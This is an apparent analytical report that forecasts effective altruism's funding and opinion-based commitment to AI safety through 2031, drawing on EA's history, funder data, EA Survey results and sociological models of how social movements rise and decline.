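# Using social movement lifecycle models to forecast effective altruism's commitment to AI safety

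## Effective altruism, its AI safety work and the idea of a movement's life cycle

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and then act on the answer. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, as an attempt to make charitable giving more effective. Many of its members now work on AI safety, meaning research and policy that aim to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. EA's AI commitment is the money, people and organizations it devotes to this work. Nobody knows how large that commitment will be in 2031, but sociologists' models of how movements rise and decline give forecasters a starting point.

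Puel (2026), in *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, observed that many people still have only a vague idea of effective altruism, which they associate with a crypto fraud and, more recently, with the AI industry.

### Origins and causes

EA's ideas go back to an argument the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. According to AFP's account in The Standard, Singer argued that if people should ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, as most agree, they should also give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference.

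Singer's argument implies a duty to give but offers little guidance on where to give. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who came to the argument as a student in 2005, found that guidance in public health data. According to Vox, a friend pointed him to Disease Control Priorities, a project that began with a World Bank report on how many years of life different health programmes could save. The best programmes did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the worst. At that ratio, $50,000 spent on the best programme saves ten times as many years of life as $50 million spent on the worst, so a donor's choice of programme can matter far more than the size of the gift.

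Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former employees of the hedge fund Bridgewater, had reached a similar view in a different way. In 2007 they founded GiveWell, which rates charities by the good they do per dollar, whereas earlier raters had mostly checked overheads and transparency. By 2011 GiveWell had settled on recommending global health charities that work in sub-Saharan Africa. In November 2009 Ord and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Some early EAs went further by "earning to give", which meant choosing highly paid jobs in order to give away half their pay or more.

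EA's three large causes are now global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, according to a list that Richard Chappell, a University of Miami professor and proponent of EA, gave AFP. The same reasoning leads to all three. If distance is no reason to discount someone's interests, EAs ask whether species is a reason, since animals suffer, and whether time is, since people not yet born will have interests too.

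### How AI came to dominate the third cause

Longtermism is the branch of EA that prioritizes the long-term future, on the view that people matter equally whenever they live. Far more people could live in the future than are alive today, and extinction would prevent them from ever being born. Even a small reduction in the probability of extinction may therefore do more good than a large benefit to people now alive. This argument applies to engineered pandemics as much as to AI, and EA donors fund work on both.

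The rationalists, an online community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, helped make AI a leading priority in EA. The two groups share many members, and Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. EA's method of choosing causes also favoured AI safety. Coefficient Giving (2025), the movement's largest AI safety funder and until recently called Open Philanthropy, compares causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money would help). AI safety was a tiny field when the funder entered it in 2015, so it scored well on neglectedness. Coefficient Giving also expects the market to leave safety underfunded, because AI companies gain from more capable systems immediately while the risks fall later and on other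 people. 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser within the movement, put AI first in its ranking of the world's problems in 2016, and AI has stayed there since, according to the organisation's *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025).

Critics doubt the arithmetic. The Economist's leader of October 2026, which Hindustan Times ran as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, objected that nobody can weigh outcomes for billions or trillions of people without enormous margins of error. It also objected that extinction is so bad that, in a crude calculation, even a slight chance of it outweighs the needs of the living. But it credited EAs with repeatedly foreseeing how fast AI would improve. That record is a reason to take seriously their judgement about which problems deserve attention, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular probability of extinction,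 and the case for prioritising AI over malaria depends heavily on that probability.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that EA currently emphasizes AI safety more than any other cause, but that global health and development has for many years received much more money (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Judging EA by what its members talk about will therefore overstate the share of its resources that goes to AI.

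### The main organizations

EA has no leader and no membership roll, but a handful of bodies recur in any account of it.

The **Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)** dates from late 2011, when Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours needed a name to register jointly as a charity. About 17 people voted, and "effective altruism" beat alternatives such as "Rational Altruist Community". CEA supports the movement, without directing it, by running conferences, local groups, courses and the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

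80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Ben Todd founded in 2011, advises people on careers that do a lot of good. In 2025 it announced that it would focus its active effort on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. It would do little or no new research on careers outside AI and devote less to building the EA community. Its staff described this as an application of EA values. The change moved effort from the movement in general to one of its causes, which shows forecasters that the AI commitment can grow while EA itself gets less support.

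Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) acknowledges that for most of its history it worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures. The new name is meant to show that it is seeking other donors. Tuna and Moskovitz have given more than $4 billion through it, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists AI safety and the EA community among the beneficiaries. Much of EA's commitment to AI safety has therefore depended on the intentions of one couple, who plan to spend nearly all their wealth while they are alive.

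Smaller donors can give through EA Funds, which pools their money in four funds: animal welfare, global health, EA infrastructure and the long-term future. The last pays for AI safety work. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, calebp, Robinson and Howie (2025) explained that both projects had to leave Effective Ventures, a parent charity that was closing down, and chose to leave as one organization. *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* reports that a few months later, only the Animal Welfare Fund had an established full-time head, and applicants to other funds had sometimes waited too long for decisions.

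EAs helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood the dangers of AI should control its development, according to The Economist's leader. The leader added that they had probably sped up the technology by creating more competitors. EA has closer ties to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, says that he is not part of EA. But a Wall Street Journal investigation, relayed by Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, found that he is number 43 on the register of the Giving What We Can pledge, and that at least 50 current and former employees, investors and executives of the company have also signed. It is hard to decide whether such people's fortunes count as "EA money", and the difficulty has grown with the company's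 value.

### The FTX collapse

Sam Bankman-Fried took an interest in EA as an undergraduate at MIT and, by his own account, went into finance to make a fortune to give away. By August 2022 his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had made him worth about $12.8 billion on paper. He had promised almost all of it to EA-aligned causes, and EAs were complaining that they had more money than good uses for it. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend the customers' money. The staff of the Future Fund, his main vehicle for longtermist grants, resigned that week, and projects that had planned around those grants lost them. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. EA, which had grown steadily until the collapse, lost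 its second major source of money and, because Bankman-Fried had been its best-known supporter, much of its reputation.

### Whether EA is a movement at all

In a life-cycle model, social movements tend to pass through the same stages in the same order, and each stage brings typical changes in how members organize, raise money and deal with outsiders. The usual stages are emergence, coalescence, bureaucratization and decline. If the model is right, a forecaster who can tell which stage a movement has reached also knows something about what comes next. EAs have themselves analyzed how movements rise and fall, and the EA Forum's topic page *Other movements* points to a collection of these analyses that Michael Aird compiled in 2020.

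All of this assumes that EA is a social movement. *Effective Altruism as a Social Movement* (Agarwalla, 2021) defines a social movement as multiple actors who pursue shared goals through collective action. An actor can be a person or an organization. Shared goals are broad aims that can justify many narrower projects, including projects that some members would never take up. Collective action is anything that requires at least two actors to coordinate, whether they all do the same thing, as voters do, or divide the work by skill and position.

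Agarwalla rejected a comparison between EA and schools of thought such as Stoicism and Structuralism, although EA looks in some ways more like a school of thought than a movement. The argument relies on MacAskill's definition of EA as both working out how to do the most good and using the findings to improve the world. Someone who only reads about Stoicism is arguably still a Stoic, but EA requires acting on the findings. Agarwalla also put mass movements such as feminism in EA's reference class, the set of cases from which one may draw lessons, partly because they often contain many smaller movements that EA could learn from.

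The definition comes from an undergraduate thesis and is broad. Agarwalla thought it close to the consensus among researchers who study how movements mobilize resources, but it also fits a company or a hospital, since both have actors, shared goals and collective action. Many sociologists add that a movement must challenge some authority or opponent. EA would barely have met that requirement while it was buying malaria nets, but it does so more easily now that it presses governments and AI companies to accept limits they would rather avoid.

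Others in EA reject the label or the comparison. In *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, Helen Toner argued that feminism and secularism are answers to questions, while EA is the question of how to do the most good with the resources one has. She did not consider familiar conclusions, such as a preference for helping poor countries, part of the movement's core. Fods12 argued the opposite in *Effective Altruism is an Ideology, not (just) a Question*. *Effective Altruism as an intensional movement* accepts that EA has core groups, growth rates and a need to mobilize people, but denies that movements in general are the right class to reason from. Another post, *Some modes of thinking about EA*, treats different descriptions as useful for different purposes, such as viewing EA as a set of organizations and leaders when seeking points of influence, or as a community and social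 network when deciding whether to attend a conference. Some people also find jobs, grants and colleagues through that network.

How we describe EA changes what a decline in its AI work would mean. If Toner is right, AI's place at the top is an answer that better evidence could overturn, and EAs might drop it while the movement was perfectly healthy. If EA is mainly a professional network, its commitment to AI will last as long as people are paid to do the work. We can learn much about EA from the histories of other movements only if it behaves like them. Agarwalla's case is good enough to justify the comparison, but fitting the definition of a movement doesn't establish that EA will follow the same course as the others.

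The movement is distinct from its **movement organizations**, the formal bodies with staff or members that pursue its goals. CEA and 80,000 Hours are movement organizations. Someone who gives away a tenth of her salary and reads the EA Forum belongs to the movement but not to either organization. Movement organizations can prosper while the movement shrinks, and the reverse also happens.

### Who wants the forecast

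Donors have the most direct use for such a forecast. By EA's criterion of neglectedness, a gift to AI safety does more good when others give less, so a donor needs some idea of what others will do. That became harder to guess on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) pointed out that the founders may withdraw the pledge and that its value moves with the share price. Within a week the shares had fallen below the offering price, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reported. No one has settled how much of the money will go to AI safety, either.

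People choosing careers have to look further ahead. A student who retrains for AI safety in 2027 will need employers to have funding in 2031 and beyond. 80,000 Hours, which encourages such moves, now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, so the work may have to continue for longer than the organization's 2025 plans first implied.

Organizations that depend on EA grants have to decide whether to hire or save, and even a close partner can misjudge what its funder will do. When Open Philanthropy committed money to GiveWell's recommendations in 2023, GiveWell did not expect the support to continue past 2025. The funder then renewed and increased it, setting aside $175 million for 2026. That money is for global health, but an AI safety group with a single large donor risks the opposite mistake of expecting support that does not come.

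Forecasts of EA's commitment to AI safety also matter to its opponents. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported in September that senior figures in the Trump administration had begun to attack EA by name, and The Economist's editorial attributed this to fear that the movement would succeed in throttling AI. An official who expects EA's support for AI safety to fade can wait, while one who expects it to grow has a reason to act early against the movement's donors and organizations.

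## Choosing a measurable outcome to forecast

Nobody can score a forecast of whether effective altruism will survive unless people agree beforehand on what would count as survival. Suppose that by 2031 CEA has closed and hardly anyone calls themselves an effective altruist, but Coefficient Giving spends $2 billion a year on AI safety. One forecaster would say the movement had died and another that it had succeeded, even if they agreed on every fact.

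"Survival" can refer to the movement's name, its organizations, its people, its money or the AI safety work that money funds, and any of these can grow while another declines. In 2026 EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made grants since 2017, in the same year that Coefficient Giving expected to almost triple its own AI grants. A forecaster who tracked only the fund would have concluded that the movement was pulling back from AI safety.

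### The name and the organizations

The best indicator of the EA name's reputation is repeated research on public opinion. Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey, did such research between February and April 2025. Zach and Oscar (CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, and its chief of staff) report that people familiar with EA mostly viewed it favourably, much as they had a year before (2026). This research came well before the Trump administration's attacks of autumn 2026. Public opinion is also a poor guide to who avoids the name. Zach and Oscar mention a job candidate who had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put EA on her résumé.

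Staff and budgets are the obvious indicators for the organizations, but mergers can distort both. CEA's core staff grew from 42 to 66 during 2025, or 57 percent. But 13 of its 38 new hires transferred from EA Funds and the operations team of CEA's parent charity. Without them, the increase would have been 11 people, or 26 percent. CEA's operating costs rose 7 percent to $21.8 million, but Zach and Oscar put the rise at 0.4 percent excluding EA Funds and an Oxford office building that CEA had taken over.

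### The people

CEA sorts the people who use its programs into tiers by how involved they are. Somebody who clicks a link in the EA Newsletter is exploring. Somebody who takes an online course or attends a regional EAGx conference is in a higher tier. People who attend EA Global, the main conference, are in a higher tier still, because CEA admits only applicants who seem ready to act on EA principles. The top tier consists of recent participants who now hold jobs that CEA considers high-impact.

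Engagement with most of CEA's programs fell moderately in 2023 and 2024. Zach and Oscar report that it grew by 20–25 percent in every tier in 2025, against targets of 7.5–10 percent. For 2026, CEA aims to grow engagement by at least 10–15 percent. It deliberately set this goal below the 2025 result because it wants to spend much of the year preparing for faster growth from 2027.

| CEA's count | 2024 | 2025 |
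|---|---|---|
| People exploring EA | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| People engaged more than once | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| People starting to take substantial action | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Recent participants in high-impact jobs | 2,250 | 2,700 |
| EA Global attendees | 2,294 | 2,943 |
| EAGx attendees | 2,866 | 3,238 |
| EA Summit attendees | 409 | 1,095 |
| Attendees at virtual events | 1,230 | 2,630 |
| EA Forum users who logged in | 11,318 | 11,419 |
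| Forum users who read 20 or more posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 |

The first three tiers overlap because CEA counts each person in their own tier and in every tier below it. The figure for high-impact jobs is partly extrapolated because CEA lost access to the data in November 2025.

CEA is measuring its own programs here, and it chose both the measures and the targets. Attendance is hard to miscount badly, but it depends on how many events CEA runs. The number of EA Summits, which are smaller events, rose from three to nine, and CEA launched a virtual conference that became its largest event. Activity was flat on the Forum, which people can use whenever they like. The 2025 figures are good evidence that CEA can fill more events, but weaker evidence that the number of effective altruists grew by a quarter.

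Another objection, from a reader on the EA Forum, was that CEA had published the tiers for only two years. If engagement had often risen or fallen by 10 or 20 percent, a 25 percent rise would be less impressive. CEA staff replied that some older data was on a public dashboard in a different format, and that they had put off maintaining the dashboard to prioritize other projects. The missing years matter a lot for forecasting. CEA calls the earlier decreases moderate, but if they were 10 percent a year, growth of 23 percent in 2025 would only have returned engagement to about its 2022 level.

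Pledges to Giving What We Can are a better sign of commitment than attendance, since they cost the signer a tenth of their income. People made 171.5 weighted pledges at EA Global and EAGx events in 2025, up 76 percent from 97.7 in 2024. Attendance at both kinds of conference grew much more slowly. The weighting counts a trial pledge as a tenth of a full one, so the 2025 figure represents 151 full pledges and 205 trials. It leaves out everyone who pledged elsewhere, and pledgers may give to any effective charity, including those that buy malaria nets. A forecaster who uses pledges should count the new ones each year, because the total ever signed rises as long as anybody signs, even in a bad year.

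None of these counts shows how long people stay, which depends on age and on when they joined.

### What effective altruists think matters most

People can stay in the movement but lose interest in AI. The EA Survey is the best way to detect this, because since 2015 respondents have rated each cause on a five-point scale from deserving no resources to being the top priority.

Global poverty clearly led in 2015. In 2019 it still received the most top ratings, followed by climate change and then AI, according to Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reported that AI and global poverty had the highest ratings in the 2022 survey, with biosecurity close behind. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) found that 35 percent of respondents gave AI the top rating and 30 percent gave it to global health and poverty, although the two causes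 tied on average rating. Ratings for most causes peaked in 2020, but AI and animal welfare have risen steadily since they entered the survey.

In 2024, 21 percent of respondents gave animal welfare the top rating and 15 percent gave it to biosecurity. With AI and global health, the total is 101 percent, so some people must have given the top rating to more than one cause. "Ranking AI first" therefore means giving it the top rating, perhaps along with another cause. In 2019, 16.5 percent of those who named a top priority named several.

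The wording of the question greatly affects the results. In 2019 Rethink Charity also made respondents choose a single broad cause, and 41 percent chose the long-term future, a category that combines AI with other catastrophic risks. Global poverty, which led on the other question, came behind it. Comparing results from one format with later results from the other could therefore suggest a large shift in opinion that never happened.

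The result also depends on who responds. Pedersen and Moss found that engagement with EA predicted people's priorities better than anything else they tested. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9 percent of EA's resources to longtermist causes, and less engaged ones 29.7 percent. AI's share could therefore fall after a successful recruitment drive, or rise after people who prefer other causes leave, without anyone changing their mind. CEA's tiers all grew at about the same rate in 2025, so recruitment had probably not changed the mix much by then.

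### The money

Grants are the most direct measure of effective altruism's commitment to AI safety. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August of that year, slightly more than in all of 2025. The 2025 figure was about a third of Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes, which its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put at just over $1 billion.

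Earlier figures are rougher. *Historical EA funding data* (Maule, 2022) adds up the public grants of EA funders and lists the first longtermist grant in 2015. It counts $139.5 million in the first eight months of 2022 for longtermism and catastrophic risks of every kind, including grants from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund.

Other funders have grown too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates AI safety grants as follows, and warns that many of its numbers are best guesses:

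| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, made 89 grants in 2025 and plans to give $20–40 million in 2026, so its giving has stayed about level while the field has multiplied in size. The Long-Term Future Fund was smaller, giving just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. Its successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million and is seeking more. A forecast of the combined spending of Coefficient Giving and EA Funds therefore depends almost entirely on Coefficient Giving.

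The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, based on the funder's public grants, while Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million. The higher figure may include grants for other catastrophic risks, or policy grants, which Coefficient Giving doesn't mention when describing its own total.

Gaps in the public databases can cause larger errors. Rubens (2025), in an update also called *Historical EA funding data*, combined the databases of EA Funds, GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with summary figures for animal charities. After removing duplicates and converting amounts to 2025 dollars, Rubens found that EA grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022. The estimate for 2025 involved some guesswork, such as doubling GiveWell's grants from the first half of the year. Readers then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database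 might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and that GiveWell expected to grant about $155 million more than Rubens had assumed. Rubens added the missing money and two funders omitted from the first version, and no longer endorsed the finding of a decline. The new totals are more complete for 2024 and 2025 but, as Rubens warned, much less comparable with earlier years.

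Grant labels can also hide AI spending. The file Maule downloaded from Open Philanthropy kept only one label per grant, so an AI grant of more than $13 million appeared as "Longtermism". One reader concluded from the labels that the Future Fund had given ten times as much to AI as Open Philanthropy, and Maule corrected this.

Even accurate totals can quickly become outdated. In March 2021, the blog Applied Divinity Studies used figures for money moved to argue that EA had not grown since 2015. GiveWell raised $595 million that year, about double its 2020 total.

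A deliberate surge in spending probably inflates the totals for 2026. Coefficient Giving believes transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It also expects new donors, perhaps including Anthropic's shareholders, and wants AI safety groups to grow before that money comes. It made the same argument about global health when it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, and it called that increase a one-off in a statement quoted by EA Funds. It has not said this about AI, where it aims to keep expanding as long as it finds good opportunities. Still, a funder that thinks money is worth more now than in two years has a reason to spend less later.

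Some of the 2026 money will pay for work in later years. Coefficient Giving's new grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. If Coefficient Giving counts such grants in full when it commits the money, its totals can fall in 2027 even if its grantees spend as much as before.

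### The AI safety work itself

The ideal indicator of the amount of work would be a yearly count of the people doing it full time. Grants are an imperfect substitute because the price of the work changes. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for more computing power and for higher salaries to compete for staff. Both may be good uses of money, but they mean that a sixfold increase in grants since 2024 has not bought six times as many researchers. Adjusting for consumer prices won't correct for this, and a reader of Maule suggested an index of knowledge workers' wages instead. The amount of work could also grow with money and people from outside EA, and it would then no longer measure EA's commitment.

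### Two questions for 2031

This report forecasts one measure of funding and one of opinion, because EA's commitment to AI safety could fail in either. A single couple's foundation could keep funding AI safety after most EAs had moved on to other causes, or EAs could still believe in it after the funding had ended.

**Question A: Will the AI safety grants of Coefficient Giving and EA Funds in 2031 be at or above their 2026 level, after inflation?**

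1. For Coefficient Giving, use the totals it publishes for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, by year of commitment. If it publishes only a minimum, such as "over $1 billion", use the minimum.
2. If it publishes no such total for either year, add up the AI grants in its public database for both years, so that the method is the same. If it still makes AI grants but publishes neither totals nor a database, the question is void.
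3. For EA Funds, add up all grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Transformative AI Fund, using EA Funds' *Grants Database* and the quarterly reports that the new fund has promised. This will include a few grants unrelated to AI, but they are too small to matter.
4. Count money that passes from Coefficient Giving to EA Funds only once.
5. Convert the 2026 total to 2031 dollars with the annual average of the US consumer price index. At 2.5 percent inflation, $1 billion in 2026 becomes $1.13 billion.
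6. Treat a renamed fund, or one that takes over the same program, as the original. If a program closes without a successor, count its grants as zero.
7. Resolve the question on 31 December 2032, to give the databases time to catch up. The answer is yes if the 2031 total equals or exceeds the converted 2026 total.

This test is demanding because the answer would be no if grants fell by half in real terms, even though they would still be roughly three times what Coefficient Giving committed in 2024.

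**Question B: Will at least 35 percent of EA Survey respondents give AI the top rating in 2031?**

The threshold is the 2024 result, which comes from about 1,850 people. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Even if opinion stayed the same, a second survey of that size would reach 35 percent only about six times in ten, so we would learn almost nothing from a narrow miss.

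Timing is also a problem, because Rethink Priorities has run the main survey every second year since 2020. A reader of Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* asked why there had been no survey in 2025, and if the pattern holds, there will be none in 2031 either.

1. Use the main EA Survey from 2031. If there is none, use the one from 2032, and failing that the one from 2030.
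2. Take the share of people rating AI risks who give them the highest rating on the five-point scale, whether or not they give it to other causes as well. Round to the nearest whole percent.
3. Keep the threshold at 35 percent, whatever surveys before 2030 find.
4. Accept a new name for the cause if it still covers catastrophic risks from AI. If the survey divides AI into several causes, use the share who give the top rating to at least one of them.
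5. Void the question if the survey no longer uses a rating scale, or if Rethink Priorities or a successor has published no usable result by 31 December 2033. A forecaster should give a separate probability for a missing survey, because the survey is most likely to disappear if the movement does.

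## Placing effective altruism on the four-stage model

A forecaster can get a starting expectation for 2031 by asking how far EA has moved through the four stages that movements are supposed to follow. Most of EA's history is easy to place, but the years since FTX collapsed in November 2022 are much harder, and the forecast depends mainly on them.

### The versions of the model

Herbert Blumer, one of the first sociologists to study how social movements develop, described four stages: social ferment, popular excitement, formalization and institutionalization. Later scholars renamed them emergence, coalescence, bureaucratization and decline. *Four Stages of Social Movements* (Christiansen, 2024) uses the newer names and illustrates the first two stages with the American civil rights movement.

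In emergence, many people are unhappy about something, but they act alone, if at all, perhaps by complaining to friends or writing to a newspaper. Black Southerners had long been discontented by the early 1950s, and the NAACP was stirring up that discontent, but nobody was yet organizing sustained mass action. In coalescence, people become aware of each other, agree on who is responsible, find leaders and choose a strategy. The Montgomery bus boycott and the lunch counter sit-ins belong to this stage. In bureaucratization, several organizations coordinate their work, trained staff take over daily operations, and leaders get more regular access to politicians. Christiansen argues that many movements fail to bureaucratize and fizzle out because volunteers cannot stay excited indefinitely. Decline usually means the end of mass mobilization, which can happen because the movement has won.

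In the 1970s, Armand Mauss, who treated social problems as a kind of social movement, divided a movement's life into five stages. The textbook glossary for Bloomsbury's *Social Problems and Social Movements* defines stages with the same names. Incipiency begins when many people become distressed by a situation. In coalescence, the movement organizes and becomes able to gather resources. In institutionalization, the government takes official notice of the movement and tries to cope with it, while the movement sets up organizations that cover a wide area. Fragmentation typically follows some success, when participants disagree about whether they have achieved their essential goals, and the last stage is demise.

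| Blumer | Modern four-stage model | Mauss |
|---|---|---|
| Social ferment | Emergence | Incipiency |
| Popular excitement | Coalescence | Coalescence |
| Formalization | Bureaucratization | Institutionalization |
| Institutionalization | Decline | Fragmentation, then demise |

The versions of the model differ mainly in how they end. Blumer's last stage is institutionalization, which Mauss put in the middle and the modern version replaces with decline. A movement with a secure place in public life could therefore be in Blumer's last stage but at its height in Mauss's version. Saying that EA has reached "the final stage" is unclear without naming the version.

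### What Tilly did and did not claim

Textbooks also credit the model to the historical sociologist Charles Tilly. Open Oregon's *Stages of Social Movements*, for example, attributes the four stages to Blumer and to Tilly's 1978 book, *From Mobilization to Revolution*. But in the opening chapter of that book, Tilly wrote that he would "generally avoid the analysis of social movements as such". He explained collective action by a group's interests, organization, opportunities and control over resources, which could combine differently from case to case.

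Anyone who cites Tilly as an authority for EA's coming decline has his view backwards. He did remark that writers on American movements largely agreed about movements' "characteristic life histories" and disagreed about why movements arise, but he was describing other people's work. Later in the book he listed seven steps of an idealized revolution, from the slow mobilization of groups that want to control the government to the return of routine rule, and added that he was not proposing a new "natural history" of revolution. Christiansen also quotes him on models in which the same sequence recurs every time. They assume what Tilly called "a convenient world for theorists, but it does not exist".

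Tilly's book is more useful for a problem it raises in defining a movement. Historians may follow a population, a set of beliefs or a kind of action, and he pointed out that these do not always change together. The women's movement, for instance, has survived large changes in its membership. In EA, participation fell after 2022, while grants for AI safety have multiplied since 2024.

### Five ways to decline

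A movement can decline through success, failure, co-optation, repression or mainstreaming. Christiansen takes the first four from F. D. Miller's study of Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a radical American student organization of the 1960s, and credits other scholars with the fifth.

Movements are most likely to succeed when they are small and have specific goals, such as stopping the construction of an airport, although the national campaign for women's suffrage also succeeded. A group that reaches its goal can adopt a new one. The March of Dimes began in the late 1930s as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects and infant mortality after scientists developed a vaccine. EA as a whole can hardly end through success, because there will always be more good to do. Its AI safety work could end this way if people came to believe the problem had been solved. EAs would then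 move to other causes, roughly as the March of Dimes did, and the movement would continue without its commitment to AI safety.

Movements usually fail for internal reasons, and Miller identified two, factionalism and encapsulation. SDS let everyone take part in decisions, which allowed factions to work within it for outside groups, above all the Progressive Labor Party. Encapsulation happens when dedicated activists grow so alike in habits and ideas that newcomers cannot join them, and the activists lose sympathy for anyone who cares about other things. Miller thought success contributed to the failure of SDS, because the organization grew faster than it could handle.

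Co-optation occurs when leaders come to identify with the authorities or companies they set out to change. Typically the authority or company offers a leader a job and the chance to change things from the inside, and the leader gradually adopts its values. Repression occurs when authorities use law, surveillance or violence to control or destroy a movement, as US agencies did to much of the New Left in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Mainstreaming occurs when ordinary institutions adopt the movement's goals and a separate movement seems unnecessary. Christiansen's example is American organized labor, which authorities once brutally repressed and which now has bargaining rights under federal law.

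Open Oregon instead treats the same five as directions a movement can take once it has bureaucratized, with decline coming afterwards. The difference matters for EA in 2026 because senior figures in the Trump administration are attacking it by name and some of its best-known members work at AI companies. Repression or co-optation would already be a form of decline in Christiansen's model, but in Open Oregon's, EA could be going through either one with its organizations intact and the decline still to come.

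### Signs that a forecaster can check

The stages are useful for coding only if each has signs that two people could check independently. The middle column below lists the textbooks' signs, and the right-hand column adapts them to EA.

| Stage | General signs | Signs in EA |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Widespread discontent; individual action; little organization | Donors compare charities on their own; essays and blogs argue for a new approach to giving |
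| Coalescence | People find each other; leaders and a strategy appear; public demonstrations | A common name, a pledge, local groups, conferences |
| Bureaucratization | Paid staff replace volunteers; organizations coordinate; leaders have regular access to politicians; the government takes notice | Specialist departments, professional grantmakers, formal rules for admission to events |
| Decline | Mass mobilization ends; factions split off; leaders join the movement's targets; authorities suppress it; institutions adopt its goals | Participation falls for several years; organizations close or drop the EA name; funders withdraw |

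Some of these signs are poor evidence on their own. Paid staff are supposed to indicate bureaucratization, but Christiansen notes that they can also fill in when enthusiastic volunteers are hard to find. We should therefore expect a growing payroll both in a healthy bureaucratic movement and in one that is losing its volunteers, so it needs to be read alongside some measure of what volunteers are doing.

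Hindsight is another problem. Tilly warned that knowing how events turned out makes it too easy to second-guess what a group did at the time. In December 2024, after two years of falling engagement, almost any coder would have placed EA in the decline stage. A year later, many would have reclassified 2023 and 2024 in light of later events.

### Effective altruism from 2009 to 2026

| Year | Events | Stage |
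|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Ord and MacAskill start Giving What We Can with 23 members | Emergence, turning into coalescence |
| 2010 | Supporters begin to form university chapters | Coalescence |
| 2011 | MacAskill and Todd found 80,000 Hours; about 17 people vote on the name "effective altruism" | Coalescence |
| 2012 | The new organizations begin to rely on paid staff | Coalescence, with a first sign of bureaucratization |
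| 2013–14 | EAs hold their first summits and open the EA Forum | Coalescence |
| 2015 | The first EA Global conferences take place; the future Open Philanthropy enters AI safety | Between coalescence and bureaucratization |
| 2016 | 80,000 Hours ranks AI as the most pressing problem | Between coalescence and bureaucratization |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy becomes independent; the Long-Term Future Fund starts making grants | Bureaucratization |
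| 2018–20 | Paid staff run the main conferences, grants and career advice | Bureaucratization |
| 2021 | GiveWell roughly doubles the money it raises, to $595 million | Bureaucratization |
| 2022 | The Future Fund makes large grants until FTX collapses | Disputed |
| 2023–24 | Engagement with CEA's programs falls | Disputed |
| 2025 | Engagement grows by more than 20 percent; 80,000 Hours narrows its focus to AGI | Disputed |
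| 2026 | Coefficient Giving expects to almost triple its AI grants; the Long-Term Future Fund closes; Trump officials attack EA | Disputed |

The emergence stage was largely over before the table begins, since Singer, Yudkowsky and the founders of GiveWell had already made their cases. The new element in 2009 was a public commitment that people could make together.

Effective altruism did go through the coalescence stage, but on a very small scale. The vote on its name is a clear example of people acquiring a shared identity, but the voters would have fit in a seminar room. They also had no opponent, since they responded to ineffective giving mainly by changing how they themselves gave.

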